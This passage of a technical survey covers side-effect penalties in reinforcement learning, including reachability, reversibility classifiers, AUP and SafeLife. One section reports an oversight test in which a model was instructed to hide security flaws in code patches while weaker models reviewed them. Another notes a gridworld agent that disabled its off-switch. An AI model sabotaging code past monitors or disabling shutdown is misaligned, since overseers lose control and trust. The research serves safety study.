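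Suppose a graph has 1,000 stored states, and the only vase is intact in half of them and broken in the other half. That gives 250,000 pairs that lead from a broken vase to an intact one. If the network wrongly places one such pair in 100,000 a single step apart, the graph will contain 2.5 false edges on average, and at least one with a probability of 92%. A single false edge is enough to make every state with an intact vase seem reachable from every state with a broken one, because the agent can apparently walk to the start of the edge, cross it, and continue from there. A penalty that used the network's distances directly would be wrong about two or three of the 250,000 pairs, while a penalty that used the graph could be wrong about all of them.

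A quasimetric network can spread an error in the same way without building a graph. If it assigns a distance of 1 from a broken state to an intact one, the triangle inequality forces it to assign short distances to many other pairs of states.

Savinov and colleagues had a milder version of the problem. They wanted to judge whether an observation was new by its highest reachability from any observation in memory, but a few wrong outputs from the network could distort this maximum. They used the 90th percentile instead.

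A designer who searches a graph has several remedies:

- **Removing long edges.** Estimates of long distances tend to be less reliable, and the search can replace a long edge with several short ones. But this doesn't remove a false edge between a broken and an intact vase in the same position, because the network gives that edge a length of one step.
- **Training several networks.** If the designer takes the largest of their estimates, a false edge survives only if all the networks agree on it. This works well against random errors. It works badly against errors the networks share, and all of them may overlook a small vase.
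- **Testing edges.** The agent can try to follow an edge, and the designer deletes it after repeated failures. This also deletes real connections that the agent is not yet skilled enough to use.
- **Requiring two separate routes.** A single false edge would then no longer connect the two halves of the graph. But neither would a real door that is the only way into a room.

### What current benchmarks measure

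Recent comparisons mostly use OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks on which an agent learns to reach goals from fixed recordings. *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its stitching tasks, in which the agent has to combine behaviour from disconnected pieces of trajectory. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, ran contrastive learning, QRL and their own extension of it, ReQRL, on the OGBench mazes. They also included GAS, a recent method that joins pieces of trajectory in a graph. These are the success rates in the large maze, in per cent:

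| Body and type of recording | Contrastive | QRL | GAS | ReQRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, full routes | 50 | 88 | 72 | 98 |
| Point, short pieces | 0 | 82 | 87 | 96 |
| Ant, full routes | 58 | 65 | 92 | 95 |
| Ant, short pieces | 7 | 13 | 92 | 89 |
| Ant, exploration | 0 | 0 | 92 | 83 |
| Humanoid, full routes | 23 | 8 | 87 | 82 |
| Humanoid, short pieces | 6 | 3 | 82 | 89 |

The two rows for the point show how treating unseen pairs as unreachable hurts performance. When the recordings contain only short pieces, distant starts and goals never appear together, and contrastive learning drops from 50% to 0%. QRL joins the pieces and loses only 6 percentage points. Both older methods do badly with the more complicated bodies, and contrastive learning is slightly ahead for the humanoid.

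Yamada and colleagues attribute QRL's weakness to its sparse constraints. QRL limits distances only along recorded steps, so the network has to extrapolate how they change along other possible motions. ReQRL therefore estimates from the data where the agent could get within several steps, and uses this to limit how quickly the distance may change around each state. It considers several steps because some motions are impossible in one. For example, a car cannot move sideways, but it can end up beside its old position by turning and driving back and forth. In a giant maze with a simulated car, ReQRL reached 60% of its goals when trained on full routes and 45% when trained on short pieces, compared with 40% and 31% for GAS.

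ReQRL also has an explicit rule for where the agent cannot go. It marks the recorded positions on a map, fills small gaps, and treats the edge of the marked area as a wall. At this edge, the training discourages distances that would lead the agent outwards. The rule suits mazes with good coverage, but it assumes that unvisited places are out of bounds, and filling gaps could erase a thin wall. ReQRL's distances also depend only on coordinates that the designer considers relevant to the goals. In the mazes, these coordinates need not include anything breakable, so a penalty based on the distances would not change if the agent broke the vase.

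The scores depend heavily on how each group sets up its experiments, so results from different papers cannot be combined into one ranking. For example, in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), QRL scores 7% on the pointmaze-large task and contrastive learning scores 33%, the reverse of their order in the point mazes above.

None of these scores measures accuracy on unreachable pairs, which is a more basic limitation for a penalty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes how each OGBench environment has five evaluation goals and an episode ends when the agent reaches its goal. The agent can therefore score only on goals it can reach. If a network gave every impossible target a reachability of 0.86, the score would drop only if this error sent the agent the wrong way on its route to a possible goal. Mazes also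 contain few one-way changes, except in variants with teleporters, because an agent can usually walk back the way it came.

Yamada and colleagues report one measure that comes closer, the share of time steps in which the agent touches a wall. An agent whose learned distances treat walls as passable should touch them more often. In the giant maze with short pieces, the humanoid touched a wall in 27% of steps with QRL and 7% with ReQRL. But clumsy walking also causes contact, and the measure doesn't cover irreversible losses, because the agent can walk around a wall.

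A direct test would use a simulator with breakable objects, where the designer knows which pairs of states are unreachable, and would compare the estimates in both directions. It would need separate error rates for reachable and unreachable pairs, because in the room with ten vases, a network that classifies every pair as unreachable is correct for 94% of pairs, yet a penalty based on it would be zero whatever the robot did.

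## Learning only whether an action can be undone

Goal-conditioned value functions and learned distances have to be accurate for many targets. A penalty that checks a single target, either the agent's starting state or its state one step ago, is much easier to compute. With one fixed target, the table of reachabilities for the room with ten vases takes only 0.4 megabytes. Much of the work on estimating whether a single target can be reached aims instead to let robots practise without a person having to put everything back after each attempt.

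### A second policy that goes back

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies on the same experience. The forward policy does the task, and the reset policy earns reward for being in states like the starting states. Whenever the forward policy proposes an action a in state s, the algorithm looks up the value that the reset policy could still achieve afterwards, and blocks the action if

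Q_reset(s,a) < Q_min

The reset policy then takes over and brings the agent back. If the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the probability that the return will succeed. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, the algorithm treats the state as irreversible and triggers a hard reset, in which a person restores the environment.

In the continuous-control tests, the reset reward was between 0 and 1 at every step and the discount factor was 0.99, so Q_reset could approach 100. Q_reset divided by 100 estimates similarity-based reachability with the starting states as the only target. The standard threshold was 10. If an agent earns nothing until it gets back to a starting state and 1 at every step from then on, this threshold blocks actions after which getting back would take more than 229 steps. A threshold of 80 blocks actions after which it would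 take more than 22.

Value estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained 20 networks with different random starting weights and blocked an action if any network's estimate of its value was below the threshold. With a single network, the agent failed to learn a pushing task and still needed many hard resets. In a gridworld, the agent explored efficiently only under the most permissive rule, which blocks an action when every network's estimate is below the threshold. The choice of rule made little difference in the continuous environments.

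Three of the five simulated environments contained irreversible states. In one, a robot arm could knock a puck out of reach, and in the other two, a running or walking robot could jump off a cliff. On the puck task, the method eventually earned the same reward as standard training with half as many hard resets, but learned somewhat more slowly. On the running task, it needed about a tenth of the hard resets and earned substantially more reward. Raising the threshold to 80 on the puck task cut hard resets by 33% while barely reducing the reward. Allowing four attempts at a return instead of one cut hard resets by a factor of 2.5, but reduced the reward by up to a quarter.

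The reset reward determines what counts as undone. On the puck task, it depended mainly on the distance from the puck to its starting position. If there had been a glass on the table, the arm could have smashed it and still earned full credit for returning the puck. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a hard reset. They also note that their method treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

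*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested the method without hard resets, so nothing would free a trapped agent. In one environment, the agent has to pass a sink that pulls harder than its motors can push. With the sink at its largest, the agent ended up trapped in nearly every evaluation run. It was never trapped in a twin environment with the same layout but a weaker pull, so the shape of the obstacle was not the cause. Without hard resets, small risks also accumulate. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 risk of getting trapped at each step has a 37% chance of still being free after 1,000 steps, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance after 10,000. One method that plans with a learned model of the environment got trapped while exploring, but its final policy crossed the sink at high speed without getting caught.

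The benchmark also lets researchers measure the error of an undo estimate. For any state, the simulator saves a copy, searches for a way back to the starting states, and then restores the copy. Shaik and Venkataraman labelled 44.9 million transitions in this way and found 28.3% of them irreversible. They call the labels conservative, but a search can miss a way back that exists, so some of these transitions may be reversible. The labels also cover only returns to the starting states.

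### Telling which state came first

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) estimates reversibility without a reset policy. A classifier learns from recordings which of two observations came first. If it is very confident about the order, the algorithm treats the transition between them as irreversible. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a glass and a rubber ball that fall off a table. In every recording, the glass is on the table first and in pieces on the floor later. The ball bounces back, so it is at table height after being on the floor as often as before, and the classifier cannot be confident about the order.

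The quantity of interest is the degree of reversibility φ(s,a), the highest probability with which any policy ever returns to s after taking action a there. This is the undiscounted reachability of the previous state. Write φ_π(s,a) for the same probability under one fixed policy π. Write ψ(x,y) for the probability that y comes after x when one picks a random visit to each from the same trajectory. If the action leads to s′, the estimate is

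φ̄_π(s,a) = E[ψ(s′,s)]

or how often the old state comes after the new one. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

φ̄_π(s,a) ≥ φ_π(s,a) / 2

A small example shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the action always leads from s to s′, and the agent then returns to s with probability α and repeats the action, or else never returns. A trajectory with k visits to each state runs s, s′, s, s′ and so on. It contains k(k+1)/2 pairs in which s comes first and k(k−1)/2 in which s′ comes first. Averaged over all trajectories, these numbers are 1/(1−α)² and α/(1−α)², so

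ψ(s′,s) = α / (1+α)

This value is 0 if the agent never returns, approaches 1/2 as the return becomes certain, and is never less than α/2. The general proof establishes this lower bound when the agent visits both states a finite number of times, and treats infinitely many visits separately.

A low estimate therefore means that the recorded policy rarely goes back. The recorded policy must be random enough for a low estimate to also mean that no policy could go back. If that policy chooses every action in every state with probability above ρ, any action that some policy can reverse with certainty within K steps has an estimate of at least ρᴷ/2.

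The algorithm draws pairs of observations at most a fixed number of steps apart, shuffles each pair, and trains a network to restore the order. Grinsztajn and colleagues use the trained network to lower the reward for transitions whose order is too easy to tell. They also use it to reject actions whose estimated reversibility is too low, drawing again from the policy until an action passes.

Their test for side effects uses a ten-by-ten board where the agent spoils grass by stepping on it but can reach the goal along a stone path. Spoiling the grass does not affect the task reward. An agent without a penalty walked across the grass, while an agent with the penalty learned to keep to the path. Averaged over ten runs, an agent using the filter with a threshold of 0.2 reached the goal and never stepped on the grass during training. But the classifier had learned from recordings of a random agent,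 which had to spoil grass to provide the examples. The filter also needed careful tuning, since at lower thresholds the agent still spoiled some grass, and at thresholds above 0.4 it never reached the goal.

In a pole-balancing task, an agent choosing actions at random kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps with the filter set to 0.4. Two standard learning agents kept it up for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The filter was trained on recordings of a random agent that lasted only 20 steps on average.

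The right threshold depends on how random the environment is. Grinsztajn and colleagues put a randomly moving agent on a board next to a cliff, with a wind that sometimes pushed it towards the edge. The table gives the average number of steps it survived, out of 250:

| Chance of a push per step | No filter | Threshold 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
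| 0.2 | 19 | 27 | 29 | 86 | 239 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 13 | 25 | 152 | 250 |

A threshold of 0.1 gives complete protection without wind but almost none with wind. A designer who tunes the filter in a simulator without wind could therefore deploy a filter that lets most dangerous actions through.

The hardest test was Sokoban, where only about 1% of actions are irreversible. With the penalty, a standard agent consistently solved all 1,000 levels. Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require at least one irreversible push, so the penalty evidently didn't prevent such pushes when the agent needed them. However, a stuck box usually makes a Sokoban level unsolvable, so the task reward already discourages most of this damage. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the penalty would protect objects that don't matter for the task.

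### Predictable order, reversible action

In Sokoban, the order can also be easy to predict even though the action can be undone. Grinsztajn and colleagues show a box pushed against a wall, where the agent needs at least 17 moves to restore the earlier state. For a policy that picks each of four actions with probability 1/4, the guaranteed minimum for the estimate is about 3 in 100 billion, which is practically the same as for an irreversible push. Their training pairs were also at most 15 steps apart, so no pair could show the earlier state returning after such a push.

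They describe the classifier's estimates in Sokoban as highly accurate, illustrate them with one episode, and report the same performance with windows of up to 120 steps. If the classifier does recognise that a push can be undone in 17 moves, it must be generalising from pushes that are easier to reverse.

Habits have the same effect as long detours. Suppose a robot takes cups from a cupboard to a table every day, and a person puts them back after the recording ends. Every recording shows the cups in the cupboard first and on the table later, so the classifier treats moving a cup as irreversible, like breaking it. Grinsztajn and colleagues warn of this error and, to counter it, rely on the agent's policy changing during training and remaining somewhat random.

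*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) makes the same criticism and replaces the classifier with a running average, for each state and action, of how often the agent returned to that state within K steps. This average still depends on how the agent usually behaves, and it counts only exact returns, which are rare in continuous environments. In two small gridworlds, the method reduced falls off a cliff by more than 99.8% and illegal actions in a taxi task by at least 99.9%. But the algorithm could also put the agent back in its previous state after a bad step, and *Learning to Undo* reports that this rollback was the critical component. The results are therefore weak evidence that the reversibility estimate is accurate. A robot also couldn't use rollback to undo physical damage such as a broken vase.

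Changes that the agent doesn't cause can also reveal which of two observations came first. If a candle burns down in the corner of a robot's camera image, its length shows the order of any two images, so even a harmless movement can look irreversible. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) used a related signal, a learned function that increases over time, as a penalty in a gridworld with vases. The signal was fairly robust to random noise, but noise correlated over time could make it less reliable.

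The penalty also lacks a baseline, so in the sushi example the agent would gain by taking the dish away before the person eats it. A designer could reduce this problem by subtracting the estimate for a no-op.

Shaik and Venkataraman argue that order classifiers also fail on objects at rest. Once an object has fallen out of reach and lies still, successive observations are identical, so a classifier cannot use their order to tell whether the agent can recover it. This matters less for penalising the action that made the object fall, because the observations before and after the fall have a clear order, than for recognising that an agent is already stuck. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains its own reversibility classifier for that second purpose.

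### What a single target cannot distinguish

Even a perfect undo estimate loses information in the full penalty. In the Box gridworld, the agent cannot get back to the start from the far side of the box, whether the box is stuck in a corner or still movable. Krakovna and colleagues tested a single-target penalty using as baselines the starting state, the result of doing nothing since the start, and the result of doing nothing on the last step. They scored the corner route 0 and the safe route 1. The single-target penalty scored 0 with all three baselines, while relative reachability and attainable utility preservation scored close to 1. The last-step baseline doesn't help because the agent also can't return to where it stood before the push.

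A filter would fail differently. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the agent can return to the start from at least one state in which the task is complete, which is not true in Box. With accurate estimates, a strict threshold would block both pushes, so the agent would never reach the goal. A threshold low enough to allow the safe push would also allow the other one.

A coarser target would solve this case. If only the box's position counts, the agent can undo the push to the right but not the push into the corner. But the designer then has to know in advance that the agent's position doesn't matter. In the Soko-coin environments, where collected coins disappear, the target would have to omit the coins as well.

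If the target is the starting state, only the first broken vase adds to the penalty. If the target is the previous state, each vase the robot breaks separately adds the same amount, so the increases don't shrink as they do in the full penalty. But knocking over a shelf with ten vases in one step adds no more than breaking one vase. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about a reward for reversibility, which is equally low whether the agent breaks an egg or sets the kitchen on fire.

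Adding one well-chosen target is enough to distinguish the two pushes in Box. The state with the box back in its original place and the agent on the far side is reachable after the push to the right but not after the push into the corner.

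## Preserving a few learned rewards instead of many states

In the Box gridworld, one well-chosen extra target was enough, but a designer rarely knows in advance which target that is. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces targets with auxiliary rewards unrelated to the task, and penalises the agent when an action changes how much of these rewards it could still collect. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the method in *Conservative Agency* and found that even randomly generated rewards led agents to avoid side effects in small gridworlds.

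### The change in attainable reward

Let Qᵢ(s,a) be the discounted amount of auxiliary reward i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues only that reward. With K auxiliary rewards, the penalty is

d(s,a) = (1/K) · Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,no-op)|

The 2019 version instead divides the sum by the total value after a no-op, so the units of the rewards hardly matter. Both values refer to the same state, so a network that estimates Qᵢ also provides the baseline, and the agent doesn't need a simulator to work out the result of doing nothing.

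Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step on which a vase is intact, and γ = 0.97. If the agent does nothing, the value is 1/(1 − 0.97) = 33.3. If it breaks the vase, only the current step earns the reward, so the penalty is about 32. Reversible actions are penalized much less. Turner and colleagues proved in 2020 that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, their values under any reward between 0 and 1 differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). This bound is 1 for one step and 8.8 for ten. The theorem gives no minimum penalty for irreversible actions, so an agent can break a vase without penalty if none of its auxiliary rewards depends on the vase.

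Relative reachability is a special case of AUP. It gives every state its own auxiliary reward, which equals 1 when the agent reaches that state. It counts only decreases in value, and it compares the agent with one that has done nothing since the start. The room with ten vases requires 102,400 auxiliary rewards.

AUP also penalises increases in value, partly to discourage actions such as disabling an off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can collect no more reward of any kind, so disabling the switch raises the value of almost every auxiliary reward. A penalty on decreases alone would not count these increases. In a gridworld with an off-switch, a version of AUP that used a model to look several steps ahead did not disable the switch, while relative reachability did. A version of AUP without the model also disabled it, because the last-step baseline misses most of a delayed effect.

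The version with the model achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds, and relative reachability did so in three. But Turner and colleagues attributed the difference to penalising increases and using the last-step baseline, and they expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same two choices. The comparison is therefore not evidence that auxiliary rewards measure damage better than states do.

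### Why a few rewards might be enough

The advantage of auxiliary rewards is that a designer may need only a few. In the 2019 experiments, each auxiliary reward assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. The experiments used 30 rewards by default, but five were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. Turner and colleagues concluded that the values of different rewards are correlated, so an action that makes one goal harder to achieve tends to make many others harder too. Without that correlation, one would expect to need an enormous number of random rewards to find one that discouraged side effects.

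The correlation is strong only for large losses. Suppose a very patient agent (γ close to 1) can stay in any state it reaches. The value of a random reward then depends only on the best state within reach. If a side effect cuts off half of all states, there is a 50% chance that the best state is one of them, so the chance that none of five random rewards detects the damage is 1 in 32. If it cuts off 0.1% of states, each reward misses the damage 99.9% of the time. In the limit γ → 1, a random reward detects damage exactly as often as a random reference state does.

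It also measures the damage less well as the environment grows. With 40 states, losing half of them lowers the best reachable reward by 0.023 on average. With 102,400 states, the average drop is only 0.00001, because another state with almost the same reward is nearly always available. A less patient agent also loses value through detours, which makes the penalty somewhat more sensitive. Still, a large environment needs rewards that depend on broad features instead of separate random numbers for each state. Turner's group had a practical reason for the same conclusion, since learning values for such random rewards would have taken far too much experience in their next, larger environment.

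### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built that environment from Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive and otherwise dies. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas in "append" tasks, and for removing red cells in "prune" tasks. Some levels contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

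Most levels also contain green patterns that have no effect on the reward and are often so fragile that removing a single cell can make a whole pattern collapse. A 26 by 26 board, the size of the benchmark levels, has about 10²⁰³ arrangements of living and dead cells, far more than the usual figure of billions of states. The agent observes only a 25 by 25 window centred on itself. Wainwright and Eckersley note that reachability is particularly hard to use in levels with spawners, because nearly every state the agent visits is unique.

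The side-effect score uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there without the agent. Moving a cell by one square counts as 0.20, moving it by five squares counts as 0.76, and removing it counts as 1. To allow for random changes, Wainwright and Eckersley average the positions of the cells over 1,000 further steps. A score of 0 is perfect, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4. They intended the score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells instead of avoiding side effects in general.

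### One number as the auxiliary reward

In their 2020 experiments, Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward and trained in three stages:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps. The recorded images, reduced in size and converted to shades of grey, train an autoencoder that compresses each image into one number. That number is the auxiliary reward.
2. A network learns for 1 million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent can collect after each action. The researchers then freeze the network.
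3. A new agent trains for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the penalty. The weight β rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1, so the agent mostly learns the task first and then learns to do it with fewer side effects.

Nobody chooses what the number represents, and like any autoencoder's output, it may leave out small fragile objects. Freezing the network keeps the penalty consistent during the third stage, but the agent may find errors in the network that training can no longer correct.

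The agents trained on sets of eight randomly generated levels. The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), without a penalty:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Higher | 27.8% of those without a penalty |
| prune-still-easy | About the same | About 75% |
| append-still (more green cells) | Lower | 63% |
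| append-spawn (random yellow cells) | 111% of that without a penalty | 39% |

The AUP agent earned competitive rewards on three of the four tasks, so it did not avoid damage by doing nothing. Its episodes took 67% as long as the first unpenalised agent's on append-spawn, but they were longer on append-still, at about 780 steps compared with 472. A second unpenalised agent with a different learning algorithm eventually earned more than AUP on append-still-easy, which makes AUP's higher rewards less impressive.

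### Two simpler penalties

To test whether the autoencoder mattered, Turner and colleagues replaced its output with a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in the reduced image. On prune-still-easy, this version did no better than the agent without a penalty, and on append-still it did slightly worse than AUP on both reward and side effects. On append-spawn it matched AUP's reward and prevented 48% of side effects. (Turner and colleagues write in one sentence that it did extremely poorly on append-spawn, which contradicts these figures and their later discussion.) A random reward can therefore be enough on one task and useless on another, and the method gives designers no way to predict which.

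The other control penalised the agent for roughly every cell that differed from the start of the episode. It matched AUP on side effects in append-still-easy and had fewer than AUP in prune-still-easy and append-still, but it earned less reward in all three. The green cells in these levels don't change by themselves, so counting changed cells is close to measuring the side-effect score directly. On append-spawn, where the environment changes constantly, this control usually earned no reward, so AUP's clearest advantage is there. In the static levels, the choice between the two penalties depends on how much reward a designer would give up for less damage.

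The researchers tuned the settings on append-still-easy, where AUP did best, and tested all these agents on their training levels. The results also varied with the levels. In later runs on newly generated append-still-easy levels, AUP with its default settings had just over half the side effects of the unpenalised agent, compared with 27.8% in the earlier runs.

### More rewards and larger encoders

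Those runs were part of a sweep that varied the number of training levels, the size of the encoder's output, the number of auxiliary rewards and the final penalty weight. Side effects generally increased with more training levels, but for each number of levels, even AUP's worst configuration caused fewer side effects than the agent without a penalty. One setting generated a new level for every episode, so agents could not memorise the levels. AUP still appeared able to reduce side effects substantially there without losing reward when the encoder output 16 numbers. This partly answers the objection about testing on training levels, but only for the easiest append task.

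For most numbers of training levels, encoders with 4, 16 or 64 outputs led to more side effects than the encoder with one, even though larger encoders can retain more about the image. Turner and colleagues found that agents improved more slowly when trained to collect the auxiliary rewards from larger encoders, which showed that these rewards were harder to learn. They presumed that the resulting value estimates were poor and caused the extra side effects, but they didn't measure the accuracy of the estimates.

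The effect of the number of rewards was more surprising. In the 2019 gridworlds, adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects. In SafeLife, one auxiliary reward worked well, while four or eight worked poorly. The researchers suspected that values are heavily correlated across rewards. That would explain why one is enough, but not why eight would be worse, which they left unexplained.

This result is hard to interpret because the runs with two, four and eight rewards kept the default encoder, which has one output. When the encoder has more than one output, each auxiliary reward is a different random mixture of them. If the experiments followed this description, all the rewards in a run were the same number, and the extra networks only learned its value again. The sweep would then not have tested whether varied rewards protect more objects than a single reward.

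The researchers also speculated that the penalty helped the agent learn its task, because AUP learned faster than the unpenalised agent once its third stage began, but they did not test this directly. With a final penalty weight β of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely, since a no-op never incurs a penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley had warned about this property of the last-step baseline. By this measure, the least disruptive action for an agent driving a car may be to take its hands off the wheel.

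### Choosing what to preserve

Later work has mostly moved away from arbitrary rewards. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained a separate "safe agent" on a signal from SafeLife that measures the agent's impact at every step. They then trained a second agent to do the task, penalising it when its action probabilities differed from the safe agent's. A safe agent trained on one task also worked on others without further training. For example, one trained to remove patterns in static levels could guide an agent that built patterns in changing ones.

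On 100 levels outside the training set, the method generally matched or beat a direct penalty on impact. In prune levels with random changes, the agent trained with the direct penalty caused little damage but failed at the task, while the SARL agents learned it. However, Miret and colleagues selected the best version of each agent by its episode length on those same 100 levels, so the results probably somewhat overstate how well the agents perform. They did not run AUP for comparison. Unlike AUP, their method also requires an impact signal from the designer.

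Auxiliary rewards can also represent tasks that someone may want done. In 2019, Turner's group suggested training an agent to handle vases, to clean, and to operate equipment, then reusing the learned values as the penalty for a more ambitious task. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes side effects as a game in which a person reveals the true objective only after the agent has started to act. Until then, the agent should maximise its expected performance over all plausible objectives. This gives designers a reason to choose auxiliary rewards that resemble plausible objectives, which an autoencoder's output may not.

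*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an AUP-style penalty as one term in a design for agents that people can correct. One possible auxiliary reward is 1 if the shutdown button still works and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the designer knows exactly what the penalty protects, but has to specify it explicitly.

### Scores in place of values, and a weight that adjusts itself

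*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* drops value functions altogether and applies AUP's formula to language-model agents. The method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, takes a list of possible actions, each with a utility assigned by the agent or its designers, and one baseline action that the designer considers safe. Several overseers give every action a score. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple rule or anything else that outputs a number. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of the baseline action:

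Δ(s,a) = Σ |qᵢ(s,a) − qᵢ(s,baseline)|

The system picks the action with the highest utility minus β·Δ. After each action it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which measures how harmful the action turned out to be, and adjusts the weight:

β ← β + η · (ℓ − α)

α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments to β. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action (ℓ = 1) raises β by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action therefore offsets 19 harmless ones, so β has no net change when 1 action in 20 is harmful. If β stays bounded, the long-run rate of harm equals α.

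The theorem needs only an upper limit. Let β̄ be a weight at which the system always chooses the baseline action. For any sequence of situations, even one an adversary has chosen, the average loss over the first T actions is at most

α + ((β̄ − β₀)/η + 1) / T

where β₀ is the starting weight. With β̄ = 3, β₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the excess over α is at most 0.037 after 300 actions and 0.0037 after 3,000. The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes harm, that the system observes each loss exactly, and that Δ is above zero for every action other than the baseline.

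The main test used 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches at different effort levels. Half of the time, on average, its instructions were to hide a security flaw in the highest-effort patch. Ten copies of the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch alongside four random files from the project. The lowest-effort patch, which never contained a deliberate flaw, was the baseline.

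For comparison, the last column of the table gives the expected share of issues solved if a weighted coin toss chose between the patches with the most and the least effort. The odds are set to let through the same share of flawed patches.

| Target rate α | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved | Solved by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
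| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of flawed patches stayed near or below their targets. But the reviewers' scores raised the share of issues solved by only about 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points over the coin toss, so it was mostly adjusting β that controlled the rate, and the scores contributed little. A variant with GPT-5.4 models supports this, since a single reviewer was enough to keep the rate within about two points of its target.

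In two text adventure games with ethical choices, the method also came close to its targets. With a target of 10%, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% in one game, and reward fell by about 9%. In the other, violations fell from 30.0% to 8.2%, and reward fell by about 24%. A gridworld experiment compared the method with ordinary AUP, using value functions as scores in both. The number of animals the agent could harm changed with the seasons, so no fixed weight suited the whole year. At nearly equal rates of harm, the method with its adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for ordinary AUP.

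### If the scores are wrong

If the overseers give a harmful action exactly the same scores as the baseline, its penalty is zero and no weight will block it. The theorem excludes this case by assumption. Very small differences in score satisfy the assumption but make the guarantee weak. Suppose a harmful action has a utility 0.5 above the baseline and its scores differ from the baseline's by only 0.01. Blocking it takes a weight of 50, and with the settings above, the system would have to take 176 harmful actions in a row before the weight rose from zero to 50. At that weight, a harmless action with the same utility and a score difference of 0.05 incurs a penalty of 2.5. The system would then meet the target but accomplish little, because it would choose the baseline almost every time.

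*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* also gives a limit on how much error the scores can contain. Let κ be the smallest penalty that any harmful action would receive from perfect scores, B the largest advantage in utility over the baseline, and σ the largest total error of the overseers. A weight of B/(κ − 2σ) is enough to block all harmful actions. If σ reaches half of κ, this formula no longer guarantees that any weight is enough.

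Better scores would not correct errors in the loss. In the software test, the researchers knew which patches contained deliberate flaws. In the text games, a language model labelled the violations, so the theorem limits only the violations that it labelled. If the model consistently misses some kind of harm, the theorem does not limit how often that harm occurs. A robot with AUP can in principle avoid breaking a vase that nobody has told it about, but a system that adjusts β needs someone to notice the broken vase and report it.

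The guarantee also limits how often harm occurs but doesn't ensure that anything is left to protect. With α = 0.05 and a loss of 1 for each broken vase, a robot could break all ten vases in its first 200 actions and still meet the target exactly. The paper notes that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

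## How estimation errors change the penalty

Every method so far estimates reachability instead of computing it exactly. An error in the estimates may have no effect on the penalty, or it may change the penalty more than the damage being measured does.

### Errors that cancel

Write R̂(x;y) = R(x;y) + e(x;y), where e is the error of the estimate. The estimated loss of a target y is then

ℓ̂(y) = max( R(b;y) − R(s;y) + e(b;y) − e(s;y), 0 )

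Only the difference between the two errors affects the penalty. If a network overestimates the reachability of "cup on the top shelf" by 0.1 from every state, the error cancels. An error that halves every reachability estimate also halves the penalty, so doubling β corrects it.

If both errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, their difference has standard deviation σ·√(2(1 − ρ)). With the last-step baseline, s and b are both one step away from the same previous state, so a network that gives similar outputs for similar inputs will often make nearly the same error for both. In that case, ρ is close to 1 and the errors mostly cancel. But a scene with a broken vase can also look much like the same scene with the vase intact, so the network may give both similar outputs and the penalty can miss the damage.

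Turner and colleagues proved in 2019 that AUP's penalty converges to its correct value as the learned auxiliary values converge. The proof requires a finite environment and unlimited exploration, so it doesn't cover the frozen network they later used in SafeLife.

### A penalty for harmless actions

Suppose an action doesn't change the reachability of y at all, and the two errors are independent and Gaussian. Their difference D has mean zero and standard deviation √2·σ. When D is negative, the cut-off turns it into zero, and when D is positive, it counts in full. The expected loss is therefore half the average size of D:

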